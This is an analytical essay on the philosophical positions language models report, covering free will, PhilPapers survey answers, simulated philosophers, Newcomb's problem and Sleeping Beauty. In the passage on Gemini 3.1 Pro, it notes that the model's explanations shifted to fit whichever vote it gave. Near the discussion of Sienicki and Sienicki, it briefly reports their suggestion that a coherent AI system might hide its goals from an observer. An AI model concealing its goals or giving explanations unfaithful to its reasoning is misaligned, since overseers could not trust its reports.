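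There is little academic work on language models' views of free will. Psychologists have questionnaires that measure belief in free will, and experimental philosophers describe a deterministic world to people and ask whether someone in it is responsible for a crime. Cova and Kitano (2014) survey such experiments in *Experimental Philosophy and the Compatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, and *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?* (2019) examines the question across cultures. Published studies that put the same stories to language models are hard to find. They would be useful because a story can test whether a model applies compatibilism or only picks the label. A model might choose compatibilism from a list, for example, and then write that a thief in a deterministic world deserves no blame.

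### The same models under other questions

Opper, an AI company, runs a web feature called AI Roundtable, in which several models vote on a question and explain their votes. In one roundtable, *Is there free will?*, nine models answered the prompt "Is there free will? Do you have free will". Six voted "cannot say", three voted "no" and none voted "yes".

Six of the nine models also answered Opper's *Does human have free will*, which had different options. These were that humans have free will and totally control the future, that natural principles control what people do but they still have free will, and "no". Five of the six chose the second option, which roughly states compatibilism.

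| Model | Free will in general, and its own | Human free will, with a compatibilist option |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cannot say | Compatibilist option |
| GPT-5.4 | Cannot say | Compatibilist option |
| Kimi K2.5 | Cannot say | Compatibilist option |
| Sonar Pro | Cannot say | Compatibilist option |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | Compatibilist option |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | No | No |

The polls differ in at least three ways, so it is unclear which change mattered. The later column leaves out the model's own free will, removes "cannot say" and adds a compatibilist answer. When it abstained, GPT-5.4 noted that the prompt did not define free will and combined two questions in a single vote. The other answer affirming free will was that humans totally control the future, which hardly anyone believes, so the compatibilist answer was the only sensible choice for a model that affirmed free will.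 The models could read one another's answers before their final vote, but the split was already five to one in the first round.

Models sometimes affirm free will when asked a plain question, instead of abstaining or denying it. In Opper's *Is free will real?*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.20 voted "yes", all on compatibilist grounds, while Gemini 3.1 Pro voted "no". The three that voted "yes" are later versions than the GPT, Claude and Grok models in the table, so either the new wording or the new versions could explain the change in answers.

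Gemini 3.1 Pro is more informative, because the same version took part in all three polls. It voted "no", then for compatibilism, then "no" again. Sceptics about free will often cite Benjamin Libet's experiments, which recorded brain activity that began before people reported deciding to move. When Gemini voted for compatibilism, it dismissed this use of Libet as outdated and said the activity was probably background noise. But it cited earlier brain activity as proof that the brain had already settled the choice when it voted "no" on whether free will is real. Each poll took only one reply from the model, so chance may explain some of the difference. Even so, the model interpreted the same kind of finding in opposite ways, each time in favour of its vote, which makes its explanations poor evidence of why it voted as it did.

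Grok 4.1 Fast was more consistent. It voted "no" both times for the same reason, that free will requires the ability to do otherwise in identical circumstances. The five models that disagreed rejected that definition and did not claim that people have this ability. The five-to-one vote therefore shows little about what the models think causes human decisions.

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) shows how important the definition of free will is. In the paper, AI agents build an argument step by step and give each step a strength score. In the free-will example, an agent labelled "Empiricist" defines compatibilist free will as responsiveness to reasons without external compulsion. It cites experiments in which people change their decisions when the reasons change, and concludes that humans have compatibilist free will. The definition gets a score of 0.82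 and the evidence gets scores of about 0.7. Few sceptics would dispute that people respond to reasons, so nearly all the disagreement is about the definition. The definition's high score rests partly on its fit with influential philosophical formulations, so the agent has treated its popularity as support for it. One of the field studies the agent cites, "Doe et al. (2020)", looks like a placeholder.

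### Whether the model itself has free will

None of the nine models in Opper's first poll claimed to have free will. Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 3 Coder did not discuss their own case, and most of the others said that algorithms and training data determine their output. A compatibilist would not accept that alone as a reason to deny free will. In the poll about humans, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a person can choose freely even though their neurons follow physical laws. About itself, it wrote that its outputs are deterministic functions of its inputs, weights and any random sampling parameters, and that the answer leaned towards "no".

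These two replies can be made consistent, because Claude also said that it lacks subjective experience and agency. A compatibilist may deny free will to a system that has no reasons or desires of its own. But that argument doesn't depend on determinism, so the model should leave determinism out of it.

*Four AI Models Wrote Themselves Catching Their Own Double Standard* (The Stochastic Parrot, October 1, 2026) reports asking 22 models about their own free will and whether their reasoning about themselves also applies to the person using them. Each model was given seven differently framed questions, most of them four times. The publication is machine-run and used a language model, Claude Opus 5, as the judge. Of the 20 models that gave usable answers, 18 accepted that the reasoning about their own output also applies to the human, while GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra declined to.

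The two GPT-6 models objected to drawing a conclusion about the universe from how software behaves. With the same weights, prompt and sampling seed (the number that starts a program's random choices), the software should in principle produce the same reply again, and the models were supposed to infer from this that the whole universe follows a script. Their objection was reasonable, because engineers can check whether a program repeats its output, but nobody can rerun the universe, and physicists and philosophers still dispute what quantum mechanics implies about determinism.

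Accepting the symmetry also doesn't imply a position on free will, since a compatibilist could accept it and conclude that the human and the model might both be free, while a sceptic could conclude that neither is. Some of the 18 may have agreed with the user only because the prompts supplied the comparison. Describing the mechanism to the models changed almost none of their answers, because they had already assumed it.

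Four of the 18 models (MiniMax M3, Kimi K3, Claude Fable 5.1 and GLM 5.3) remarked partway through an answer that they had been treating the human more generously than themselves. The Stochastic Parrot does not settle whether these remarks reflect real self-examination or a learned style of writing. The judge comes from the same developer as one of the four, which is another reason for human coders to check the labels.

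### Why self-description does not settle it

Porter reached a far more positive conclusion about models' free will by giving ChatGPT-4, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus a dilemma about a self-driving car that could either hit two pedestrians or veer off a cliff and kill its passenger. Each model scored both outcomes from −100 to +100 and then chose. All four sacrificed the passenger at first, but switched to letting the pedestrians die when Porter told them that the passenger was their mother.

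Porter then raised the number of pedestrians until each model gave up its mother, and repeated the exercise with friends pleading with the model.

| Model | Pedestrians needed | With friends pleading |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 |

Finally, the models reviewed their decisions. All four reported inconsistencies, three disagreed with some of their earlier choices, and two proposed changes to their moral framework. Porter reads this as evidence of free will in a functional, compatibilist sense, because the models weighed outcomes, responded to new reasons and corrected themselves.

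A compatibilist can reasonably treat such behaviour as relevant, because on that view free will consists of capacities like these. But the test was easy to pass. Porter would have rejected the hypothesis if the decisions had not changed with the passenger, but a spreadsheet that gave extra weight to mothers would also have changed its output. The models have no mothers, so their answers may be predictions of what a person would do. It is also unclear whether the scores produced the decisions. In the version with friends, ChatGPT-4 scored both outcomes at −100 and still chose one, and o1-preview gave an outcome −175 on a scale that stopped at −100.

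The self-reviews are weaker evidence than the choices. Porter asked the models to reflect on any cognitive dissonance (discomfort at their own inconsistency) they had experienced, and treats their replies as showing that they experienced it. But language models learn from many human descriptions of inner conflict, so they can write a convincing one whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it. The prompt did allow the models to stand by all their decisions, but a useful control would have been to give each model a perfectly consistent set of decisions to review. If it reported inconsistencies there too, its self-criticism would be just compliance with the request.

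Porter considers the objection that the models merely imitate human values and replies, following Dennett, that values can be authentic wherever they came from. That may be right, but a model with authentic values could still describe its own processing inaccurately.

The same problem arises when models deny having free will. They may have learned the denial from text about machines or from training in how to talk about themselves, and either way it would not show how they work. List and Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University, avoid this problem because neither relies on what a model says about itself. List asks whether the best explanation of a system's behaviour treats it as an agent with goals, alternatives to choose from and control over its actions, but he does not claim that any current system meets these conditions. Martela goes further, saying in ZME Science's *Does AI have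 free will?* that large language models fulfil three conditions for free will.

### Why compatibilism comes first

One explanation for the absence of libertarian answers is that models learn from what philosophers write, and libertarianism is a minority view among philosophers. Claude Opus 4.7 cited the PhilPapers majority when it voted "yes". But a model that reproduced philosophers' views in proportion would still choose libertarianism about one time in five, so the absence fits better with models always giving the most common view.

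Models may also overstate how much experts agree. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (Shi and Haupt, 2026) found that models asked to simulate philosophers gave them overly similar views, partly by treating specialists in the same field as if they mostly agreed. A model that answers by simulating an expert may therefore favour compatibilism more than experts do.

But 26% of the models denied free will, more than twice the share among philosophers, and academic philosophy does not explain the difference. Popular writing on neuroscience and physics is a plausible source. The denials in Opper's polls relied on brain experiments and physical causes much more than on philosophers' arguments. All five models in the January 2025 poll also chose physicalism about the mind, and a model that describes people as physical systems may be less likely to choose libertarianism than either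 of the other two views.

Another possibility is that models tend to reconcile opposing sides. Compatibilism lets a model accept a scientific picture of the world without telling the user that nobody is responsible for anything. Opper's polls give this some support, since four models abstained when they could and chose the middle option when they could not, which is consistent with avoiding conflict. The double question in the earlier poll weakens the comparison, though, because a model that attributed free will to humans but not to itself could reasonably abstain.

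Researchers could test whether models choose compatibilism mainly as a compromise by adding "cannot say" to the three-way question about humans and counting how many still choose it. They could also state compatibilism more harshly, such as "A person can deserve punishment for an act that was settled before they were born." A model that chooses compatibilism mainly to reconcile opposing views should be less likely to accept this version than the usual wording. If it accepts both versions and applies them to particular cases, compromise becomes a less likely explanation.

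Models may also favour compatibilism because it has the better arguments. Their agreement with philosophers cannot settle this, because philosophers may have been persuaded by the same arguments that the models copied. A fairer test would present a model with a new objection to compatibilism in two versions, one sound and one with a hidden flaw, matched for length and tone. If the model's answers depend on the quality of the argument, they should shift more after the sound version. Researchers could separately tell the model, falsely, that most philosophers are libertarians. If that shifted its answers more than the sound objection did, deference to the majority would be the better explanation.

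The debate among the six models gives some reason to expect models to defer to one another. Sonar Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all mentioned the other models' agreement when defending their final votes, and Claude took the five-to-one split as a sign of compatibilism's strength. That split is weak evidence for compatibilism, because the five models that agreed were trained on much of the same text.

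## What models say on the questions put to professional philosophers

David Freeborn has put a variety of AI models through the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which has 100 questions, including one on free will. Northeastern University quotes Freeborn as saying that the models "tend to compress the disagreement space", meaning that most of them pick the same side on many questions that split philosophers. The agreement was surprising because companies market some of these models, such as Claude and Grok, as ideologically different.

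The models also differ from philosophers in favouring vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, and in treating reasons, not value, as the basic concept in ethics. On this view, friendship is good because people have reasons to want it. Freeborn also thinks the models' answers resemble two clusters of views, "Bayesian rationalist" and "effective altruist". Bayesian rationalists treat beliefs as probabilities that people should revise as evidence comes in, and effective altruists look for the uses of money and time that do the most good. Northeastern's summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size.

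Freeborn suggests training data and system prompts as possible causes. Training data could make models' answers differ from philosophers' even if it were all philosophy, because a survey counts each philosopher once, while a model learns from what philosophers publish. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong has more reason to write an article about it than a colleague who eats meat and rarely thinks about it. Published arguments may therefore favour vegetarianism more than the profession does.

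People have put surveys of philosophers to language models since the GPT-3 period, when OpenAI's early models answered the 30 questions of the 2009 survey. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, from January 2025, gives a fuller record, covering five models. Four of them (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2) gave matching answers to 24 of 40 questions, if leaning towards a view counts as holding it. Some of these matches mean little, since hardly any philosopher doubts that the external world exists. But the four models also agreed on questions that divide philosophers, saying that moral facts exist independently of what people think, that a person's identity over time depends on psychological continuity, and that what counts as knowledge varies with context.

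Four philosophers chosen at random would be unlikely to agree this often. About 59% of philosophers are compatibilists, so all four would be compatibilists about 12% of the time (0.59⁴), and free will is one of the less divided questions.

The same four models disagreed about eating animals. GPT-4o chose veganism, Claude chose vegetarianism, and Gemini and Grok chose eating meat. The leaning against meat that Freeborn found may therefore be more recent or depend on the prompt. The four models also disagreed about the best general theory of ethics. GPT-4o and Claude chose virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Grok chose consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and Gemini combined consequences with duties. Later models have not settled on moral realism either. In one exchange, GPT-5 defended it and Claude Opus 4.1 argued against it.

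### Imitating 277 philosophers

Shi and Haupt tested whether a model can reproduce philosophers' disagreements when given information about each philosopher. They collected the public profiles of 277 philosophers and 5,281 answers these philosophers had given to the survey's 100 questions. For each philosopher, they told the model to be a professional philosopher at a certain university, with a certain PhD, up to five areas of specialisation and up to eight areas of interest, but left out the name. The model then chose from the survey's options for one question.

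Shi and Haupt coded the answers from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept), with a step of 0.25 between neighbouring answers such as "lean toward" and "accept". They then measured how far the answers to each question spread around their average:

variance = (1/n) × Σ_i (x_i − average)²

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and it measures a typical distance from the average. The last column below gives it in steps of the answer scale.

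| Respondents | Average variance per question | Standard deviation in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after extra training | 0.028 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 0.6 |

When imitating philosophers, every model gave less varied answers than the philosophers themselves did. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher it imitated. Llama did so on seven, including the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has divided philosophers for decades.

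The temperature setting accounts for some of this, though nobody knows how much. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, so each always gave its most probable answer. Suppose a model has learned that a philosopher has a 59% chance of being a compatibilist, and the profile adds no useful information. At temperature 1, the model would produce about 163 compatibilists among the 277, but at temperature 0 all 277 would be compatibilists, with no variance, even though the model's probabilities were right. Shi and Haupt chose the setting to separate what the models had learned from random sampling, and they leave the effect of temperature to future work.

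#### The specialist effect

The models varied their answers with the profile, but often too much. In the full survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to hold an Aristotelian view of practical reason. Across the models, the difference averaged 69 points.

Shi and Haupt call this a specialist effect, and some of the associations look like word-matching. On the "biological" view of personal identity, a person survives for as long as the same living organism does. GPT-5.1 attributed this view to philosophers of biology so consistently that the correlation between specialism and answer was 0.93, out of a maximum of 1. In the full human survey, no correlation between a specialism and a position was above 0.29. Philosophers of biology study evolution and organisms, and the survey reports no significant tendency among them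 to accept the biological view of persons.

In other cases the models correctly predicted a large difference. For example, 78% of specialists in philosophy of religion believe in God, 61 points more than among other philosophers, and GPT-5.1 reproduced that pattern well.

Temperature 0 could exaggerate these effects too. If a model assigned the Aristotelian view a probability of 40% for most philosophers and 66% for specialists in ancient philosophy, its most probable answer would be "no" for everyone in the larger group and "yes" for every specialist. A correct difference of 26 points would become one of 100. The setting can't create an association that is absent from the model's probabilities, but it can turn a weak one into a stereotype. The human sample also has fewer than five specialists for some of the disputed pairings, so Shi and Haupt say only that those effects may be spurious.

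#### Answers that move together

Philosophers' answers to different questions are loosely correlated. Physicalists about the mind, for instance, tend to be atheists (a correlation of about 0.52). To compare these patterns in humans and models, Shi and Haupt used principal component analysis, which finds combinations of questions on which answers vary together. The top six combinations accounted for 22% of the variation among the human philosophers and 28% to 34% among the models' philosophers, so the models' philosophers differed from one another in fewer independent ways.

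The bundles also differed in content. The strongest human bundle mixed logic, metaphysics and philosophy of mind. Claude's strongest bundle mixed questions about consciousness with arguments for God's existence, and GPT-4o's was mostly about the mind. Shi and Haupt infer that models group questions by surface topic instead of by the deeper connections philosophers see.

That inference needs more human data than the study had. The philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered, mostly by skipping subjects outside their fields. If they had skipped at random, only about ten of the 277 would have answered both questions in a typical pair (277 × 0.19²). A correlation from ten people is very imprecise, so even an excellent imitation would match the human pattern poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.156 between its pattern and the human one, but nobody knows how high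 a perfect simulator would have scored.

The models' errors were smallest on whether other minds exist and among the largest on arguments for theism. Shi and Haupt conclude that models do well where there is consensus, but consensus also makes answers easy to guess. Nearly all philosophers accept that other minds exist, so an imitator that always says yes will almost always be right. On arguments for theism, the models' typical error was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while someone who ignored the profiles and always gave the human average would have had a smaller error, about 0.41.

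#### What extra training changed

Shi and Haupt then tried to improve Llama 3.1 8B's imitations with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one response in a pair over another. The preferred response was a philosopher's real answer, and the other was its opposite, so "accept" was paired with "reject". They used 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers.

The training brought the distribution of correlations between questions much closer to the human one, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence by 60%. But it also made the imitated philosophers even more alike. The variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the model now gave all of them the same answer. This is roughly what one would expect if profiles are weak predictors of a person's views, because the training would then reward the model for giving everyone the more common answer, which is the preferred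 one in most pairs. Shi and Haupt mention overfitting and the small number of examples as other possible causes.

These results show how the models portray the philosophy profession. They don't directly measure the models' own positions, because the models were prompted to answer as somebody else.

The narrowing also appears outside philosophy. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated respondents with people who had answered the World Values Survey, and the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only about 24% of the human figure. Attitudes to homosexuality in Singapore were a partial exception, at up to 70%, perhaps because the models had learned that people there disagree about it.

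### Imitating physicists, and an objection

*Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) reports a more favourable result on a narrower subject, the debate between scientific realism and instrumentalism. Scientific realists hold that successful theories are at least roughly true and that unobservable things such as electrons exist. Instrumentalists regard theories as tools for prediction and make no claim about what lies behind the phenomena. An earlier survey had asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate 30 statements on this subject from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had GPT-3.5-turbo impersonate each of the 535 people and rate the same statements.

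For physicists, the prompt gave only professional details, such as field and years of research. The model's average rating still differed from the physicists' by only 8.4 points per statement. The gap was 0.3 points for "Electrons exist" and 24.6 for the claim that general relativity is a tool for predictions and not a revelation of nature's order. For philosophers of science, the average gap was 8.9 points. GPT-4 and GPT-5-nano had similar average gaps for physicists, 8.6 and 8.5 points, so a much newer model brought no improvement.

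As in Shi and Haupt's study, the model's ratings varied less than people's, which the averages don't show. The human standard deviations were larger by 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The model's ratings clustered in a bell curve, while people's were often spread evenly or concentrated at one end of the scale. Real physicists disagree about whether theories describe reality, but the simulated physicists mostly agreed and held the view mildly.

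Pizzochero and Dellaferrera also report that the simulated people were more coherent than the real ones, by 7.7 points for physicists and 5.0 for philosophers, and "provocatively suggest" that machines might be the better philosophers. The result depends on their formula:

coherence = 50 − (average standard deviation of a respondent's ratings)

The scoring reverses the ratings of instrumentalist statements, so that a high rating always means realism. A respondent who rates every realist statement 100 and every instrumentalist one 0 gets the maximum consistency score of 50, but so does a respondent who takes no side and rates them all 50. A committed realist who doubts a few of the claims scores lower than either. Since the model avoided the ends of the scale, at least part of its advantage may come from giving moderate ratings rather than from having a consistent view.

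Sienicki and Sienicki (2025) object on other grounds in *Simulated Coherence, Absent Minds*, arguing that producing the words of a believer isn't the same as believing. They say people reach coherence by working through conflicts between their ideas, whereas a model's coherence is a by-product of predicting text. They also warn of "confirmation through construction", in which a researcher writes a category into the prompt, gets it back in the answers, and treats it as a finding.

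The warning applies well to the philosophers of science, whose prompts named their positions. Answers that sound like structural realism are unsurprising when the prompt includes "Your position in the debate on scientific realism is structural realism". The warning applies less well to the physicists, because their prompts contained no philosophical view. The simulated physicists were still more realist than the simulated philosophers, as in the human survey, though the model understated the gap.

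The experiment doesn't show that GPT-3.5 believes in electrons. But the broader claim that such answers are only "belief-shaped noise" is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a coherent system might be hiding its goals from an observer. They base this largely on two working papers by one of them, and nothing suggests that GPT-3.5-turbo was hiding anything when it rated statements about general relativity.

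### Newcomb's problem

The agreement among models is most striking in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally under uncertainty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the field's best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. Before the choice, a very reliable predictor put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

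Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Let p be the probability that the prediction is right. The expected amounts are:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000. Taking one box yields more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

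Under causal decision theory, only an act's effects matter. The person's choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more either way. The total is $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the opaque box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty.

Neither side has convinced the other. One-boxers point out that people who reason as they do end up rich. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has set up the game to reward irrationality, and that even a one-boxer who wins the million could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. In the 2020 survey, about 39% of philosophers took both boxes and 31% took one, while the rest were undecided or rejected the choice. The wider public seems to split about evenly.

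The answer to this puzzle matters in practice because two copies of one AI model can be in a similar position. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1. A causal reasoner facing an exact copy of itself defects, as does the copy, so each gets 1. An evidential reasoner treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so both cooperate and each gets 3.

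### The smoking lesion

If models simply followed evidential decision theory, they should give a less popular answer to another problem. In this problem, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, even though smoking does not cause it. Someone who enjoys smoking has to decide whether to smoke.

Some invented numbers show the conflict. Suppose 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. People with it have a 90% risk of cancer, compared with 1% for people without it. Smoking is worth 1 unit to this person, and cancer is worth -100.

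| | Chance of cancer, given the act | Expected value, given the act |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 1% = 72.2% | 1 − 72.2 = −71.2 |
| Don't smoke | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 1% = 18.8% | −18.8 |

Under the simple form of evidential decision theory, a person should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that they have the genetic lesion. Under causal decision theory, they should smoke, because smoking doesn't affect whether they have the lesion and adds 1 unit either way.

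Most people find the evidential advice silly here, since it means giving up a pleasure to avoid learning something. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) treats the smoking lesion as one of a class of problems where causal theory does better. Defenders of evidential theory reply that a person who notices a craving for cigarettes already has evidence of the lesion. Once they take the craving into account, smoking adds no further evidence, so even evidential theory lets them smoke.

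Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory as an alternative to causal and evidential decision theory. An agent following it treats a decision as the output of a procedure and chooses the output that would lead to the best result wherever that procedure runs. The agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem because a good predictor has in effect already run the procedure. In the smoking lesion problem, the agent smokes, since the lesion does not run the procedure.

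| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Both boxes | Smoke |
| Evidential, simple form | One box | Don't smoke |
| Functional | One box | Smoke |

### Sleeping Beauty

The Sleeping Beauty problem is about probability rather than what to do. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she doesn't know which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

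"Thirders" say 1/3. If the experimenters ran the procedure 100 times, they would expect 50 awakenings after heads and 100 after tails, so a third of all awakenings would follow heads. A second argument doesn't rely on repetition. If the coin landed tails, Monday and Tuesday look the same to Beauty, so she should consider them equally likely. If she learned that it was Monday, she should consider heads and tails equally likely, because the experimenters could have waited until Monday night to toss the coin. The three possibilities (heads and Monday, tails and Monday, tails and Tuesday) are therefore equally likely, and only one includes heads.

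"Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair, Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up at least once, and waking up has told her nothing new. If she then splits the remaining 1/2 equally between the two tails days, learning that it is Monday should raise her confidence in heads to 2/3 (1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/4)), which is odd because the coin may not have been tossed yet. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping the answer at 1/2 even when Beauty learns that it is Monday, but they have to give up the usual rule for updating on evidence.

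Betting doesn't settle the dispute, because the right odds depend on how often Beauty bets. If she bets at every awakening, she loses money in the long run unless she gives heads a probability of 1/3, but if she bets once per experiment, she should use 1/2.

### What the models answered

In early 2026, an informal experiment asked seven models for their "personal answers" to Newcomb's problem and Sleeping Beauty, and for their confidence as a percentage. Four models were American (Gemini 3, Grok 4, ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). All seven took one box in Newcomb's problem and answered 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty. In a follow-up question about the smoking lesion, six chose to smoke, Kimi with low confidence, and Qwen declined to answer because the question asked for a personal answer. Several of the companies have since released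 stronger models.

Functional decision theory recommends taking one box and smoking, and some of the models mentioned that theory. This is weak evidence that they follow it. A model that had learned the most popular answer to each puzzle separately would give the same two answers, and so would an evidential theorist who accepts the reply about cravings. Even specialists find it hard to work out what a theory recommends in a given case. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, so the person can see the million before choosing. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* concludes, "perhaps surprisingly", that evidential theory still recommends taking one box.

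The experiment included a better test. The experimenter asked whether the models would change their minds if the opaque box held $1,001 instead of $1 million. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the evidential sums are now:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,001 ≈ $991
- both boxes: $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001 ≈ $1,010

Taking one box pays more on average only if the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both boxes. Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini still chose one box, though Gemini became much less confident, and Qwen again declined to answer.

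The experimenter took switching as a sign that a model had not been reasoning from principle, but DeepSeek's switch seems more likely to be a sign that it had. It assumed 99% accuracy, worked out the two amounts and chose the larger, as an evidential theorist should. Grok worked out nearly the same amounts, about $990 and $1,010, and still took one box. At that accuracy, causal, evidential and functional decision theory all recommend taking both boxes, so none of them explains Grok's choice. It may have been sticking to the textbook answer. Claude argued that the logical structure had not changed, which would be right for a perfect predictor but not for one that errs once in a hundred cases.

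These were single conversations, not repeated trials, and two of the models ran in the experimenter's own accounts, where stored preferences could have affected their answers. Repeating the questions anonymously gave about the same results. Other runs also had the same main result. In a 2026 comparison that ran the PhilPapers questions several times, Claude Opus 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2 took one box every time. In the January 2025 run, only Gemini 1.5 took two boxes, and its explanation was muddled. Two-boxers deny that the present choice can influence the past prediction. Gemini instead rejected one-boxing because it would assume that the past prediction influences the present outcome. The prediction does influence the outcome, since it determines what is in the box.

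### Why models might agree on one box

The experimenter suggested five explanations for the unanimous answers. The training text may favour them. They may be the answers that ordinary verbal reasoning reaches most easily, since one-boxing follows from asking which choice makes more money. The people who rate responses during post-training may prefer these answers because they sound thoughtful and cooperative. Whatever makes a model good at other tasks may also lead it to these answers. The fifth possibility is that the answers are correct.

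Some evidence suggests that training text influences models' answers to Newcomb's problem. One-boxing is much more popular on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, than among academic specialists, and *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* asks why decision theorists in the two places "disagree so much". Forum members have written about the problem at length on the open web, where their posts are easy to collect as training text, while much of the academic case for two-boxing is in journals and books. Freeborn's "Bayesian rationalist" cluster also fits the forum's outlook fairly well. If this explanation is right, models that one-box do so because more of the writing on the open web favors that choice.

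There is also evidence that competence leads to one-boxing. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an act is evidence about things it doesn't cause. Among the models of that time, those that reasoned better about decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were those that scored higher on general tests. Those models therefore disagreed with each other more than the seven tested in 2026 did, but the more capable of them already tended to make the choice that all seven later made.

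More capable models may favour one-boxing because they have usually been trained on more text, including more of the arguments for it, and are better at the expected-value calculation that supports it in the standard version. The trend therefore does not necessarily show progress towards the truth. Academic decision theorists, who have studied the problem more closely than anyone, tend to take both boxes.

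Models may also choose one box because they see themselves as predictable. Many describe their output as the predictable result of an input and a set of weights, as they did when asked about free will. An agent that believes a predictor can simulate it exactly has an unusually strong case for taking one box. Researchers could test this explanation by asking a model what a human stranger should do and what it would do itself. If the explanation is right, the model should recommend one box to the stranger less often than it chooses one box for itself.

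### What agreement among models is worth

Suppose seven people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and all seven say yes. If they reached their views independently, the agreement favours "yes" by about 17 to 1 (0.6⁷ / 0.4⁷). If six of them copied the seventh, it favours "yes" by only 1.5 to 1, the same as a single opinion. Language models are partly independent of one another, but nobody knows how independent they are on philosophical questions.

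For questions with known answers, researchers can at least measure how often models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at cases in which two models both chose a wrong option. On one large collection of test results, random guessing would have produced the same wrong option in 12.7% of these cases, and every pair of models exceeded that rate. Some of the overlap occurs because models are related. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer in 97% of such cases. But the overlap was also greater between more accurate models.

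If better models converge on the same answers even when those answers are wrong, we would expect them to converge on one-boxing in Newcomb's problem whether or not it is rational. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that one-boxing is rational.

Polling more models doesn't necessarily produce a more reliable answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions with known answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but someone without the answer key could not have told which model to trust, and nobody has an answer key for free will or Newcomb's problem.

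Choosing models from different companies doesn't help much either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers to difficult science questions, and gave them with high confidence. The comparison covers only 46 questions, and at least one of its results could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the larger studies.

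Models often give the same answer even when no answer could be wrong. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in a range of categories and scored each model by how surprising its choices were, given the other models' choices. The most unusual model, phi-4, averaged 5.3 bits of surprise, which corresponds to an answer that about one in 40 other models would give. The fifteenth most unusual averaged 2.1 bits, or about one in four, and the remaining 90 scored lower. So when models agree on a philosophical position, they have not necessarily reached it by weighing the arguments.

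Agreement is evidence of a common cause. When Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Kimi all take one box in Newcomb's problem, a private policy at one company can't explain it. The cause has to be something they share, such as the text they learned from, similar post-training methods, training on one another's output, or the same good argument. Only some of these would count as value loading. It would count if the models had all picked up a preference for cooperative-sounding answers from human raters, but not if they agreed because they can all multiply $1 million by 0.99 to get the expected payoff.

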